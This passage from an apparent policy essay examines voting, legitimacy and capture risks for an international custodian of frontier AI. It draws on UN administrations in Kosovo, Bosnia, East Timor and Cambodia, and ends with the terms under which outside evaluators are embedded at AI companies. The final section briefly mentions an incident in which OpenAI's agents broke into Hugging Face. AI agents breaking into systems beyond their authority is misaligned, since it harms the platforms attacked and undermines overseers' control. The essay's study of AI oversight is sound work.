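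States could also buy some of that equity as voting shares. If they bought *s* points, the American share of the vote would be 52/(77 + *s*), which is at least two-thirds only when *s* is 1 or less. A single country could therefore end American control of major decisions by buying two points. If states bought all 23 points, the United States would need another 14⅔ points to reach two-thirds, and the other founders would have 15 between them.

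This assumes that the 10 per cent for countries in good standing carries votes, which is unclear. The draft treaty at the end of the note lists influence over decisions as a benefit for members, and many of these countries would not be members. If the 10 per cent carried no votes, the United States would hold 52/67 of the votes, or 77.6 per cent, and would keep its two-thirds until states had bought more than 11 points.

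MacAskill proposes a second condition that would prevent all this. At least two-thirds of the nine founders would have to agree to a major decision, so the United States would need five other founders. The draft treaty omits this condition and requires only two-thirds of the votes. This is probably an oversight, since MacAskill presents the condition as a meaningful constraint on American power and warns that many of the note's details are likely to be wrong.

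The gap matters because major decisions include those about the constraints meant to stop the AI from being loyal to any single country or person. Under the draft treaty, a United States with two-thirds of the votes could loosen those constraints without any other government's consent. It could also amend the treaty, including the voting rules. The draft also omits the split weights and the off-switches, though both are in the main proposal.

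The off-switches would create a different kind of veto. The note does not specify whether the leader of one of the nine founders could use them alone. If so, any founder could halt the project at any time. If each founder independently had a 90 per cent chance of being content to let the project run, there would be only a 39 per cent chance that all nine were. Requiring three founders to act together would make accidental or opportunistic shutdowns rarer, but would also make it harder to stop the United States in an emergency.

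The draft treaty describes itself as an interim arrangement, to be replaced by a permanent one within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. But it has no rule for what happens if the members miss that deadline. If the interim treaty continued, the United States would have a reverse veto over ending it, because amendments need two-thirds of the votes and the other members could never have more than 48 per cent.

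### The US-China council in the MIRI draft

Scher and colleagues would give the United States and China equal power. The two countries would initially be the only members of an Executive Council that would set policy, adopt the budget and appoint the director of the technical body. Each could block any new policy and veto any decision of the technical body. Scher and colleagues would let the council grow but want to limit the number of states whose agreement is necessary. If each member independently had a 0.9 probability of approving a sound proposal, a council of two would pass 81 per cent of sound proposals, and a council of five with the same powers would pass 59 per cent.

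For training runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the vetoes would make the agreement stricter. Inspectors from both countries would have to be at the site and approve the run in writing before it began, so either side could block it. This suits a treaty that puts preventing a dangerous model ahead of gaining a useful one, though either government could also obstruct harmless projects to hurt the other's companies.

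The vetoes could weaken the agreement when its limits need to change. Suppose researchers find a way to train a dangerous model with far less computation. The director could lower the thresholds at once, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless both countries approved it. A government whose companies were about to use the new method could wait for the lower thresholds to lapse. The drafters could reverse the default, so that an emergency limit stayed in force until both countries agreed to lift it. The director would then have much more power, and a mistaken limit could last for years.

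Inspections raise a similar problem. The Executive Council would have to approve any "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site. Read on its own, the article on voting would let China refuse an inspection in China and the United States refuse one in the United States. Scher and colleagues take the idea from the Chemical Weapons Convention, but there a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's executive council vote within twelve hours to stop it, and neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in the vote. States have been reluctant to use even this procedure, and none did in the convention's first twenty-five years. The MIRI draft also relies on the United States and China checking on each other with their own intelligence services.

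Both countries would also have to agree before the limits could be relaxed. The restrictions are meant to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous. A government could keep them in place because it still saw a danger, or because it was behind in AI and wanted to hold its rival back. The other country could escape them by abandoning the agreement, which is easier for a state with its own chips than escaping Resolution 1244 was for Kosovo's government.

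### The price of great-power membership

Defenders of the veto argue that without it the strongest states would stay out. At the San Francisco conference that founded the UN in 1945, smaller countries objected to the veto. The American senator Tom Connally told them that defeating it would mean tearing up the Charter, and he tore up a copy. Scher and colleagues make a milder version of the argument, writing that their agreement's voting rules reflect "underlying geopolitical realities". A body without the United States or China could not control the chips and models they possess.

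The argument is convincing when applied to creating a body, because no vote can make a great power hand over its models. But a veto does not guarantee membership. The League of Nations' Council generally had to decide unanimously, so the United States would have had a veto, but the Senate refused to let it join.

Great powers have also accepted bodies in which they had no veto. In 1991 the Security Council created the UN Compensation Commission to pay victims of Iraq's invasion of Kuwait. The same fifteen states sat on the commission's governing council, but most decisions needed only nine votes and no permanent member could block them. The commission awarded about $52 billion. However, that money came from Iraqi oil, whereas an AI custodian would hold American and Chinese property. The permanent members would probably have been less willing to give up their veto over property of their own.

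The veto over ending a body may be the easiest for states to give up in advance, because they cannot be sure whether they will later want to end the body or keep it. The United States wanted a Kosovo mission that its rivals could not close, and later wanted to close it over their objections. A government that could end up in either position has some reason to accept a rule that lets four out of five members end the mandate.

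The founders of an AI body would still have to decide what happens when even that vote fails. If the body held the only copy of a dangerous model, an expiring mandate could leave the model with no lawful guard, or return it to an owner no better able to control it than before. An open-ended mandate would be safer in that case. Expiry makes more sense for an order shutting down ordinary data centres, whose owners should not need China's or America's permission to switch them back on after the emergency.

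## Legitimacy: by what right the body rules and who can hold it to account

A body is legitimate when the people affected by its decisions accept its right to make them. It can have the owners' consent and a workable voting rule and still lack this acceptance. People may accept a body because of how it came to power and how it decides, for instance through elections, hearings and appeals (legitimacy by procedure), or because it provides something they need, such as safety or electricity (legitimacy by results).

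Legitimacy is different from both legality and popularity. The UN mission in East Timor had full legal powers under a Security Council resolution, but no East Timorese had voted on it. Voters often dislike a government without doubting its right to govern. Perry argued in *Bosnia, an Intellectual Raj* (2003) that the lack of protest against the High Representative's imposed laws and dismissals suggested that most Bosnians tacitly agreed with them. But people may also keep quiet because they are afraid or expect protest to achieve nothing. Even if most Bosnians did agree, people can be glad to see a corrupt minister go without accepting that a foreigner may dismiss anyone without a hearing.

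Knoll, in *Legitimacy and UN-Administration of Territory*, traces many of the tensions in these missions to foreign and local officials who govern side by side but appeal to different sources of authority. An administrator can point to his mandate and an elected mayor to her voters, so neither has an obvious reason to give way.

### The critique of trusteeship

Critics mainly object that the people governed by an international administrator cannot correct him. He can write a law, enforce it and choose the judges who apply it. Immunity keeps his mission out of court, so people harmed by a bad decision cannot sue. They cannot vote him out either, because he answers to foreign governments, whose own voters rarely notice what he does. Even a well-meaning mission will be slow to fix its mistakes, because the people who notice them first cannot force a change.

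Ralph Wilde goes further in *International Territorial Administration* (2008) and questions whether international organisations have any right to rule a territory. Colonial governments claimed to rule for the benefit of people who could not yet govern themselves. The UN General Assembly rejected this reasoning in 1960, when it declared that a lack of preparation should never be a pretext for delaying independence. Wilde argues that international administration revived the idea and escaped the same criticism because people assumed that an international organisation, unlike an empire, had no selfish interests. He thinks this doesn't answer the objection, because even a selfless trustee decides for other people that they are not ready to govern themselves. Audits and complaints offices might improve how an international organisation governs without giving it the right to govern.

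Wilde's critique applies more strongly to Bosnia than to the Saar. The League governed the Saar mainly because France and Germany both had claims there, regardless of what anyone thought of the inhabitants' abilities.

In *Travails of the European Raj* (2003), Knaus and Martin of the European Stability Initiative, a research institute, compared the international mission in Bosnia to British rule in India. Braithwaite, director of communications for Paddy Ashdown, the former British party leader who was then High Representative, called the comparison "preposterous". In *Letter to the Guardian*, he pointed to a war that he said had killed 250,000 people (later research documented about 100,000 deaths) and left half the population homeless, and said that many Bosnians had pleaded for foreign intervention. On this view, the realistic alternative to foreign rule was more war, or government by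 the men who had fought the last one.

This defence rests on results, so its strength depends on what each administration prevented and whether it kept its emergency powers after the emergency ended.

### East Timor: from consultation to shared government

Sérgio Vieira de Mello, who ran the UN mission in East Timor, could appoint or dismiss anyone in the civil administration, including judges. In December 1999 he set up a National Consultative Council of eleven East Timorese and four UN representatives, but he did not have to follow its advice. Jarat Chopra, who resigned in March 2000 as the mission's head of district administration, compared the UN's legal position to that of a pre-constitutional monarch.

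East Timorese leaders complained that foreigners held nearly all the senior posts and that few of them spoke a local language. The independence movement had just won 78.5 per cent of the vote in a referendum, and its leaders had expected to share in governing. The mission's cost of more than $500 million a year, roughly ten times the territory's own budget, added to the resentment.

The UN had to bring in foreign administrators at first because militias and Indonesian troops had destroyed most of the territory's buildings, and the Indonesians who had held the senior administrative posts had left. But that does not explain why East Timorese had so little say over what the administrators did.

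Vieira de Mello changed course in July 2000 and formed the mixed cabinet. In October an entirely East Timorese National Council replaced the consultative council, but he still chose its members and could refuse to enact what it passed. By December the East Timorese ministers were threatening to resign, complaining that they had titles without real power or resources.

In August 2001 about 91 per cent of registered voters turned out to elect an assembly to write East Timor's constitution. Fretilin, the party that had declared independence in 1975, won 57 per cent of the vote. An East Timorese cabinet under Fretilin's leader, Mari Alkatiri, then ran daily government, while Vieira de Mello kept the final say until independence in May 2002. Orford (2010), in *International Territorial Administration and the Management of Decolonization*, writes that the UN had tried to reduce Fretilin's influence,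 for reasons she finds unclear. If she is right, the mission was distancing itself from the party most voters preferred, and the councils it had appointed were unlikely to correct that mistake.

There is little survey evidence on how ordinary people saw the mission. The Asia Foundation polled East Timorese in early 2001, but mainly about what they knew of the coming election. The leaders' complaints are well documented, but nobody can say how many villagers shared them. The high turnout shows that people accepted the election the UN organised, but not whether they accepted two years of UN government. The promise of independence probably made that government easier to tolerate.

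### Kosovo: immunity and the poisoned camps

The UN Interim Administration Mission in Kosovo, or UNMIK, wrote its own immunity into local law. Its head, Bernard Kouchner, signed UNMIK's *Regulation No. 2000/47* (2000) that August and backdated it to the mission's first day. The regulation made the mission and its property immune from any legal process. Staff were immune for their official acts, and local courts could not try the most senior officials for anything they did in Kosovo. This protection would continue after the mission ended.

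Two provisions softened the rule. The UN Secretary-General had to waive a staff member's immunity if he thought the immunity would obstruct justice and waiving it would not harm the mission's interests. Claims commissions were to settle claims for injury or damage, unless the harm arose from "operational necessity". Both provisions left the decision with the UN or with bodies that the mission and the NATO-led force set up themselves.

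Kosovo's Ombudsperson, who investigated complaints against the authorities, criticised the regulation in 2001. International organisations normally have immunity so that the host government cannot interfere with them. In Kosovo the mission was the government, so immunity protected it only from the people it governed. The Ombudsperson pointed out that no democratic state gives itself such complete protection.

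The Ombudsperson's own office was not fully independent either. Under UNMIK's *Regulation No. 2000/38* (2000), the head of the mission appointed the deputy ombudspersons and could remove the Ombudsperson. Human Rights Watch reported that the mission answered the office's complaints late or not at all. In 2006 a new regulation limited the office to complaints against Kosovo's own institutions. According to *Reviewing Governmental Acts of the United Nations in Kosovo* (2007), the mission's human rights rules bound everyone who held public office but did not expressly mention the head of the mission. In 2001 the head of the mission kept suspects in a bus bombing in custody by executive order after judges had ordered their release.

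UNMIK set up a Human Rights Advisory Panel in 2006 to hear complaints against the mission. The Panel could decide whether UNMIK had violated somebody's rights and make recommendations, but its *Annual Report 2010* says the Panel "is not a court and cannot order compensation".

Its best-known case began in 1999, when ethnic violence drove thousands of Roma from their homes in Mitrovica. About 600 of them ended up in UN-run camps next to the Trepča smelter and its mining waste, where the soil was full of lead. A UN human rights expert later found that reports of poisoning were available as early as 1999. According to Euronews (2019), the UN began to protect its own peacekeepers in 2000 but did nothing for the camps' residents until 2006.

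The residents asked the UN for compensation in 2006, and two years later 138 of them, about half of them children, complained to the Panel. In 2009 UNMIK changed the Panel's rules so that it could not hear a case while the UN's own claims process was open, and the Panel had to drop this one. The UN rejected the compensation claim in 2011, saying it amounted to a review of how the mission had carried out its mandate. The Panel then reopened the case.

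The Human Rights Advisory Panel (2016) found that UNMIK had violated the residents' right to life, subjected them to inhuman and degrading treatment, and discriminated against them as members of the Roma, Ashkali and Egyptian communities by leaving them in the camps. It recommended a public apology and adequate compensation. The mission's new head expressed "regret" about the residents' health and referred the question of compensation to UN headquarters. UNMIK (2016) reminded journalists that the Panel was "not a tribunal but an advisory body".

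In May 2017 the UN announced a trust fund to be financed by voluntary contributions. Prishtina Insight reported a target of about $5 million. The fund was to pay for health services, economic development and infrastructure projects that UN Peacekeeping said would benefit these communities more broadly, rather than compensate the people who had fallen ill. By March 2019 no member state had contributed, according to UN News' *UN must provide redress for minorities placed in toxic Kosovo camps* (2019). Eight years after the Panel's opinion, Civil Rights Defenders' *The situation of lead-poisoned Roma communities in Mitrovica, Kosovo, must be resolved* called the fund "largely unfunded" and said victims had still received no compensation. In April 2025 Society for Threatened Peoples' *Roma in Kosovo* (2025) was still calling on the UN to take responsibility.

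The Panel established what had happened and who was responsible, but it could not order payment, the mission could change the Panel's rules in the middle of a case, and the states that could have paid had no legal duty to do so. The Council of Europe's *International Organisations acting as quasi-governments should be held accountable* argues that accountability requires a means of punishing misconduct as well as reviewing it, and Kosovo had only a means of review.

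Outsiders can sometimes apply the pressure that is otherwise missing. *Guarding the guards* examines cases in Bosnia and Kosovo in which third parties set human rights standards for international missions, checked their conduct and imposed penalties. This is more likely when several outside bodies compete to do it and when the mission's backers or contractors are vulnerable to human rights demands. Campaigners supported the poisoned families, but governments lost little by ignoring them.

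### Bosnia: the "Bonn powers"

Bosnia's High Representative began in 1995 as a mediator with no power to impose decisions. By 1997 wartime leaders were still blocking the return of refugees and the creation of shared institutions. That December in Bonn, the Peace Implementation Council, the group of states and organisations that supervises the settlement, agreed that he could impose laws and dismiss officials.

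These "Bonn powers" produced some benefits. An early decision gave all Bosnian cars licence plates that no longer showed which side a driver came from, and people began to cross the old front lines more freely. Later decisions imposed property laws that helped owners recover around 200,000 homes. Nationalist parties had little reason to pass such laws, because their supporters were often living in those homes.

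High Representatives also used their powers more often. Knaus and Martin count 31 uses in 1998, 54 in 2001 and 153 in 2002. By the end of 2002 High Representatives had dismissed more than a hundred people, none of whom could appeal to an independent body. Ashdown dismissed 60 elected politicians on 30 June 2004, according to a commentary from Harvard's Belfer Center.

Some of these decisions had little to do with the peace. In 1999 the High Representative dismissed Mile Marčeta, the mayor of Drvar, who had campaigned for refugees to return. Croat extremists had beaten him badly, and the official reason for his dismissal was that the attack and continuing threats prevented him from doing his job. In November 2000 a coalition of non-nationalist parties backed by Western governments came to power in an election. The next day the High Representative imposed ten laws, on subjects as ordinary as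 weights and measures.

The courts are the most revealing example. In 2000 the High Representative's office created a procedure for investigating complaints against judges and prosecutors, but it led to only six dismissals in the whole country. The office then decided to make every judge and prosecutor resign and reapply, including those who had passed a review and received life tenure. This moved the burden of proof from the accuser to the judge. The Council of Europe objected that it was disguised discipline without the usual safeguards. In May 2002 the High Representative suspended ten judges, and after that hardly any judge dared to criticise the plan. This is a good reason to doubt Perry's inference that silence means agreement.

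Knaus and Martin accept that emergencies can justify such powers. They take their model from Machiavelli, who admired the Roman republic for giving a dictator special powers for at most six months. Under this model, the emergency must have limits set by facts anyone can check, such as the presence of armed paramilitaries, and someone other than the ruler must enforce those limits. Bosnia met neither condition, because by 2002 the "emergency" included inefficient tax collection and the High Representative decided for himself when it was over.

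In 2000 Bosnia's Constitutional Court held that it could review laws the High Representative had imposed, because they took effect as Bosnian laws. Officials he had dismissed also went to court, but dismissals were harder to challenge. In 2006 the Constitutional Court ruled that dismissed officials had no effective remedy and that this violated their rights. The High Representative responded in March 2007 with an order barring domestic proceedings that challenged his decisions. That October the European Court of Human Rights rejected a complaint from other dismissed officials, because it regarded the High Representative's acts as those of the UN, over which it had no jurisdiction.

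*The High Representative in Bosnia-Herzegovina* (2022) described Bosnia, after more than 25 years of supervision, as at best a "controlled democracy". It blames the three main ethnic groups for failing to work together. Knaus and Martin would add that politicians who can leave hard decisions to a foreigner have less reason to compromise. Both explanations fit the outcome, and one country's experience cannot show how much each matters. The case for independent review is the same either way. Seizing a transmitter that is broadcasting incitement may be too urgent to wait for a hearing, but a panel could have reviewed a mayor's dismissal a month later with little risk to the peace.

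### Whom an AI custodian would govern

In Kosovo, the people who had to obey the mission were largely the people it was meant to protect. A custodian of frontier AI would give orders to a few people on behalf of a very large number, and the two groups' interests would often conflict.

Developers would receive the orders. They have good lawyers and the support of influential governments, so they are unlikely to suffer in silence like the families in Mitrovica. They would still need written reasons and a right of appeal, because a refusal could ruin a company and an official might refuse for bad reasons. Users would feel the decisions indirectly, like the Europeans who abruptly lost access to two American models in June 2026. States outside the body might face penalties under rules they had no part in making. Under MacAskill's plan, for example, members would shut them out of trade in AI if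 they trained models above the threshold.

Everyone else would be exposed to the risk of an accident or attack. They have the most at stake and would find it hardest to be heard, since a person whom a model might harm in two years does not yet know it. If only developers can appeal, every successful appeal loosens the controls, so somebody would also need the right to argue that the custodian had approved something dangerous.

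None of this is necessary for a body that only inspects chips or stores weights that nobody uses, because such a body guards machines and is not a government. Nobody votes for the guards at a bank vault, and nuclear inspectors don't seek the consent of the people who live near a reactor. Member governments can consent to such a body by treaty, and their parliaments can approve it in the usual way.

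The objection fails once the body decides who may use a model and for what. A custodian that gave computing time to one country's hospitals and withheld it from another's would be distributing something people need. One with a monopoly would also decide how its models behaved and whom they served, and its choices could affect more people than the Kosovo mission governed. Physical custody can also harm people who never asked for the custodian's services. The UN harmed the families in Mitrovica by where it housed them and how long it left them there.

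### If a custodian's model caused harm

Suppose an international custodian approved a model for running electricity grids, and the model caused a blackout in which people died. If a company had supplied the model, the families could sue it, but if the custodian had the UN's usual immunity, a court would dismiss a case against the custodian before hearing any evidence. The families could then use the custodian's own claims process, but the custodian might reject their claim as a challenge to a policy decision, as the UN did over the lead poisoning in Kosovo. Transferring models from companies to such a body would therefore take away a remedy that people now have.

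The UN treated the victims of Haiti's cholera epidemic in much the same way. Peacekeepers brought the disease to the country in 2010, and nearly 10,000 people died. The UN refused to consider compensation claims, and American courts upheld its immunity. The UN eventually set up a voluntary fund, which Prishtina Insight compares with the one for Kosovo.

Evidence would be another difficulty. A blood test could show that a child in Mitrovica had lead poisoning, but proof that a model caused a blackout might depend on records that only the custodian held. International organisations usually have the right to withhold their archives from national courts.

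Without immunity, a court in the host state could order the custodian to hand over a model or stop a shutdown, and the host government could use lawsuits to gain control. But the founders could protect the weights and chips from seizure and still let people claim compensation. There is a precedent in nuclear law. Under conventions from the 1960s, the operator of a nuclear plant must pay for an accident whether or not it was at fault, usually up to a limit, and must carry insurance. Such a rule would work better for a blackout than for a catastrophe, which no insurer could cover and for which money might mean little.

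The founders would also have to decide whether immunity covers contractors. Kosovo's regulation extended it to contractors working for the NATO-led force. Under MacAskill's plan, companies would do the development work, so a similar clause could protect an AI company from lawsuits it would face today.

The AI proposals do much more to protect governments from one another than to protect individuals from the body. MacAskill relies on voting thresholds, split weights and off-switches. The IOCCR plan lets a minority of states shut down the chips, and the MIRI draft gives the United States and China a veto over the technical body's decisions. MAGIC and the Oxford blueprint leave control to their member states. An injured person or a developer refused permission could use these checks only by persuading a government to act. The wider literature has a similar emphasis. *International AI Institutions*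 sorts 49 proposals for new bodies into seven models, including scientific consensus-building, joint research and the enforcement of restrictions, but none of the seven is a body for reviewing the others' decisions.

The designs would still differ in how much protection national courts could give. Under the MIRI draft, companies would keep their chips, and governments would presumably enforce many of the limits through their own laws. An American company could then challenge its government's order in an American court, much as Bosnia's Constitutional Court could review laws the High Representative imposed. If a custodian owned the chips and gave its orders directly, its decisions would be more like the High Representative's dismissals, which no court could overturn.

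The UN has shown that it can accept stronger review. The Security Council used to freeze the assets of suspected terrorists without giving them a hearing. In 2008 the European Union's highest court annulled the European measures against one of them, Yassin Kadi, and in December 2009 the Security Council created an ombudsperson to examine requests for removal from its sanctions list. Since 2011, when the ombudsperson recommends removing a name from the Al-Qaida list, the name comes off after 60 days unless all fifteen members of the sanctions committee agree to keep it or one of them refers the case to the Security Council. The Security Council gave up some control because it needed European governments to enforce its sanctions and a European court had obstructed that enforcement. An AI custodian that depended on national courts and regulators would be open to the same pressure, but one with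 its own chips, staff and off-switches would have less reason to accept review.

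## Capture: when the supervised run the supervisor

An international body is captured when its powers come to serve the ends of the people it was sent to supervise. This can happen even if the body has the owners' consent, a workable voting rule and an independent court above it. *State Fragility, the Peacebuilder's Contract* (Barnett 2009) describes the extreme case in peace missions, where the foreigners become "little more than the agent of local élites", who then control how the mission's money is spent.

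An official can be captured without being corrupt. If he cannot read the language and signs whatever a ministry drafts, he is as useful to the ministry as an official who takes bribes. Capture is also harder to see than open resistance. When the Khmer Rouge kept the UN out of its part of Cambodia, everyone knew that the UN did not govern there. A captured body still appears to be in charge, and its approval makes other people's decisions look impartial.

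Legitimate local ownership is hard to tell apart from capture, because local people make the decisions in both cases. The difference is whether the mission's founders intended that. In East Timor, the UN handed daily government to a cabinet whose leading party had just won an election, as the mission was meant to do. In Cambodia, the founders wanted the ministries kept neutral until the vote, but the ruling party used them to campaign.

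### How dependence becomes capture

A mission arrives with a deadline and a small foreign staff, most of whom do not speak the language and have never seen the files. It has to pay the teachers that month, so it keeps the officials who know how. Those officials then decide what the foreigners see and when. They also decide what happens to an order after the mission signs it, because the mission seldom has anyone in the district to check. If the mission presses them too hard, they can work more slowly, and the public will blame the mission for the unpaid teachers. So the mission stops giving orders the officials would resist, and reports the ones they accept as progress.

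Barnett models this as a game between the mission and the country's leaders. The mission wants liberal reforms, but it puts stability first because it has little money or time and wants to avoid casualties. The leaders want to stay in power, and they want the mission's money and recognition. The two sides rank the game's four possible outcomes differently.

| Outcome | What happens | Mission's ranking | Local leaders' ranking |
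|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | Leaders accept the reforms as presented | 1st | 4th |
| Compromise | Leaders endorse reforms that leave their power intact | 2nd | 2nd |
| Confrontation | One side threatens or uses force, or the mission threatens to leave | 3rd | 3rd |
| Capture | Leaders direct the mission's resources to their own ends | 4th | 1st |

Either side can start a confrontation, so neither has to accept an outcome it likes less than that. The leaders prefer confrontation to full cooperation, and the mission prefers it to being captured. That leaves compromise and confrontation, and both sides prefer compromise. Barnett calls the result the "peacebuilder's contract", in which the mission supplies money and recognition and the leaders supply stability and verbal support for reform.

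The prediction depends on the mission preferring confrontation to capture. A mission that could not survive a confrontation would rank it last, and the leaders could then hold out for capture. Barnett allows for this when he says capture is more likely amid extreme violence, where foreigners depend on warlords to reach the people they came to help.

*Compromised Peacebuilding* (Barnett, Fang and Zürcher 2014) developed the idea into a formal model with a third player, a local elite outside the government. Compromise was still the typical result, even when the country's elites preferred liberal democracy to the status quo, because impatient missions give governments more resources than they would otherwise get. A government can therefore gain by holding out on reforms it wants anyway. A second elite with a veto makes compromise even more likely. Barnett and colleagues illustrate the model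 with missions since 1989 but do not test it. They consider compromised missions better than the alternatives.

The economist Ariel Rubinstein's simpler model shows how much a side can lose by being impatient. Two sides take turns proposing how to divide a gain, and each values a gain one round later at a fraction of its value now. If that fraction is *a* for the side that proposes first and *b* for the other, the first side gets (1 − *b*)/(1 − *ab*) of the total. When both fractions are 0.9, a mission that proposes first gets 53 per cent. If the mission's fraction falls to 0.5 because its mandate is about to expire, it gets 18 per cent.

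### Cambodia, 1992–1993

The Paris agreements gave the UN control over five fields of Cambodian government so that no party could use the state to win the election. On paper this applied to all four factions, but only one had a full government to control, according to *Implementation of the Paris Accords*, part of a study of the mission from SIPRI, a Stockholm peace research institute. That faction was the State of Cambodia, which Prime Minister Hun Sen and his Cambodian People's Party ran from Phnom Penh.

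The mission had about 22,000 people at its peak, but most were soldiers. Its civil administration branch had a little over 200 international staff for a state with well over 100,000 employees, or roughly one for every 500. Some 3,600 UN police watched a local force of around 50,000.

They also started late. Peace Accords Matrix's *UN Transitional Authority* records Akashi's announcement that the UN would begin taking control on 1 July 1992, less than eleven months before the vote. No earlier mission had tried anything similar. Lyndall McLean, the branch's deputy director, said the mandate listed what to control but gave no guidelines on how. Her staff had to write the rules as they went, and most of the rules they finished came too late. She called the requirement to examine all financial records and administrative decisions "totally unrealistic", if only because the staff lacked the language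 skills.

The ministries objected most to showing the UN their instructions before issuing them. Without the right to read them first, the mission often learned of decisions only afterwards. The Foreign Ministry negotiated an aviation agreement with Malaysia without involving the UN. McLean said that financial control "failed abjectly", but a 1994 conference in Singapore concluded that the mission had done well in finance and foreign affairs and worse in security. McLean is more convincing because she was criticising her own branch's work.

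The police mattered most for the election. The Ministry of National Security, nominally under UN supervision, directed undercover groups that infiltrated opposition parties and tried to split them. Other groups attacked opposition members and offices. The government's police seldom arrested anyone for such crimes, because most of the suspects had connections to the government.

The mission had recently tightened security when political violence declined after January 1993, but it could not be sure whether its policy had worked. A secret UN report later attributed the decline to an order from the ruling party's own leaders. According to the SIPRI study, the UN's measures may have achieved less than people thought, or the party may have feared that more violence would expose its undercover groups.

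In January 1993 the mission began sending a team to spot-check the provinces. It found "widespread and persistent use" of the state for the ruling party's campaign. Gérard Porcell, the head of civil administration, resigned in February because he was frustrated that the UN would not deal more firmly with either Hun Sen's government or the Khmer Rouge. He later agreed to stay until the election. Akashi defended the mission's record, saying that by March its supervision was so intrusive that Hun Sen compared its methods to Pol Pot's. McLean thought the UN had influenced how officials behaved but had never controlled them.

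Akashi could dismiss officials and occasionally did, but he had nobody to replace them. The Khmer Rouge had already withdrawn its cooperation, and if Hun Sen had done the same, there would have been no election. On Barnett's account, the mission could no longer risk confronting him.

The UN performed much better where it did the work itself. Its electoral staff hired 4,000 Cambodian registrars, built a Khmer-language computer system and registered 4.6 million voters, including thousands in Khmer Rouge areas. About 90 per cent of them voted in May 1993. The royalist party, FUNCINPEC, won 45 per cent of the vote and 58 of the 120 seats, while Hun Sen's ruling party won 38 per cent and 51 seats. The mission was probably not wholly captured, since it ran an election that the ruling party lost.

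Hun Sen's party alleged fraud, and in June some of its leaders announced the secession of several eastern provinces. The secession collapsed within days, but it showed the winners what they might face if they governed alone. They also needed Hun Sen's party to adopt a constitution, because that took a two-thirds majority of the new assembly, or 80 votes, and FUNCINPEC and the two smaller parties had only 69. Prince Norodom Sihanouk arranged a coalition in which his son Norodom Ranariddh, the leader of FUNCINPEC, became First Prime Minister and Hun Sen became Second Prime Minister. The two parties divided the ministries, but Hun Sen's party kept most of the provincial administration and the police. In July 1997 his forces drove Ranariddh out, and Hun Sen remained prime minister until 2023, when his son succeeded him.

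The two-thirds rule would have forced a coalition even if the UN had controlled every ministry. The UN's failure to control them all helps explain why the loser was the stronger partner. *The Mirage of Modern Political Order in Post-Conflict States* finds a similar pattern in East Timor and Afghanistan, where powerful elites undermined the government that outsiders wanted, largely with resources the interventions had given them.

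### Kosovo: the mayors who came first

In Kosovo the local rulers took office before their supervisors arrived. Yugoslav forces withdrew in June 1999, and the Kosovo Liberation Army, the Albanian guerrilla force that had fought them, appointed mayors in most municipalities and occupied public buildings. The UN had few administrators to send, and its police took months to arrive in large numbers, so it often had to work with the officials already in office.

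That December the mission's head, Bernard Kouchner, agreed a compromise with the main Albanian leaders. The leaders would dissolve their rival governments, and a local official and a UN official would jointly head each department of a new administration. Unlike Hun Sen's party, the former guerrillas lost some of what they had taken. In municipal elections in October 2000 their main political party won about 27 per cent of the vote against 58 per cent for its moderate rival, which took most of the town halls. NATO troops and UN police were by then the strongest forces in Kosovo, so a losing mayor could not count on a police force of his own.

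In the Serb-majority north, Serbia kept paying teachers, doctors, judges and municipal staff. These employees had little need to capture the mission because they could ignore it. Some drew a second salary from Kosovo's budget without changing their loyalties. The UN opened an administrative office in northern Mitrovica only in late 2002, and Kosovo's government was still closing Serbian-run offices in January 2025.

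### The company that builds the models

A custodian of frontier AI would need engineers, and Forethought's "Intelsat for AGI" would rely on contractors such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Its draft treaty would require two-thirds of the votes to choose the company, set the safety policy or pass intellectual property to a private firm. Governments should keep those decisions, but the contractor would supply most of the evidence for them. Only the contractor's engineers would know the code well or remember which tests an earlier version of the model had failed.

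If the members fell out with the contractor during a training run, they would have much the same problem as Akashi. They could dismiss the company, but a replacement would need months to learn the system, and the members might fear that a rival outside the project would overtake them. A contractor that knew this could get its way on many small points without breaking its contract.

Hiring two companies would give the project a fallback and people able to check the contractor's work. It would also divide the computing power and give more people access to the secrets. MacAskill allows for several contractors but does not require them.

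The engineers' pay could divide their loyalties, as Belgrade's salaries did in northern Kosovo. An engineer on loan to the project who still held shares in her old company would stand to gain if that company kept the contract. The project could require her to sell the shares, but it would then have to match what a frontier company pays.

### Evaluators who need the company's permission

Companies have begun to admit outside evaluators, on terms that show how supervisors come to depend on the companies they supervise. Evaluators have good reason to want to work inside these companies. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught problems that arose much earlier in development, such as those behind the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for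 sharing models. Some of the worst risks may also come from models that a company uses only internally, and those risks depend on how well the company monitors the models.

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, access similar to that of its own staff. The company reportedly cannot veto what they publish (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026) but can require them to redact certain sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Anthropic explains that some of its safety information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026).

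METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose whether they depended on redacted material, but readers cannot judge that material for themselves.

OpenAI's terms, announced in November, are narrower. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks to examine the company's alignment tests. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI must approve the evaluators and decides whether to grant their requests for more access. OpenAI can ask for redactions, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The full report will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's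 board.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer arrangement, with six people working inside OpenAI for four months. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes some of the conditions. OpenAI may request the redaction of confidential evidence, but it may not do so solely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

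Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee level" access in September. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots but says they fall short of that promise. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also found them much more restrictive than that. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

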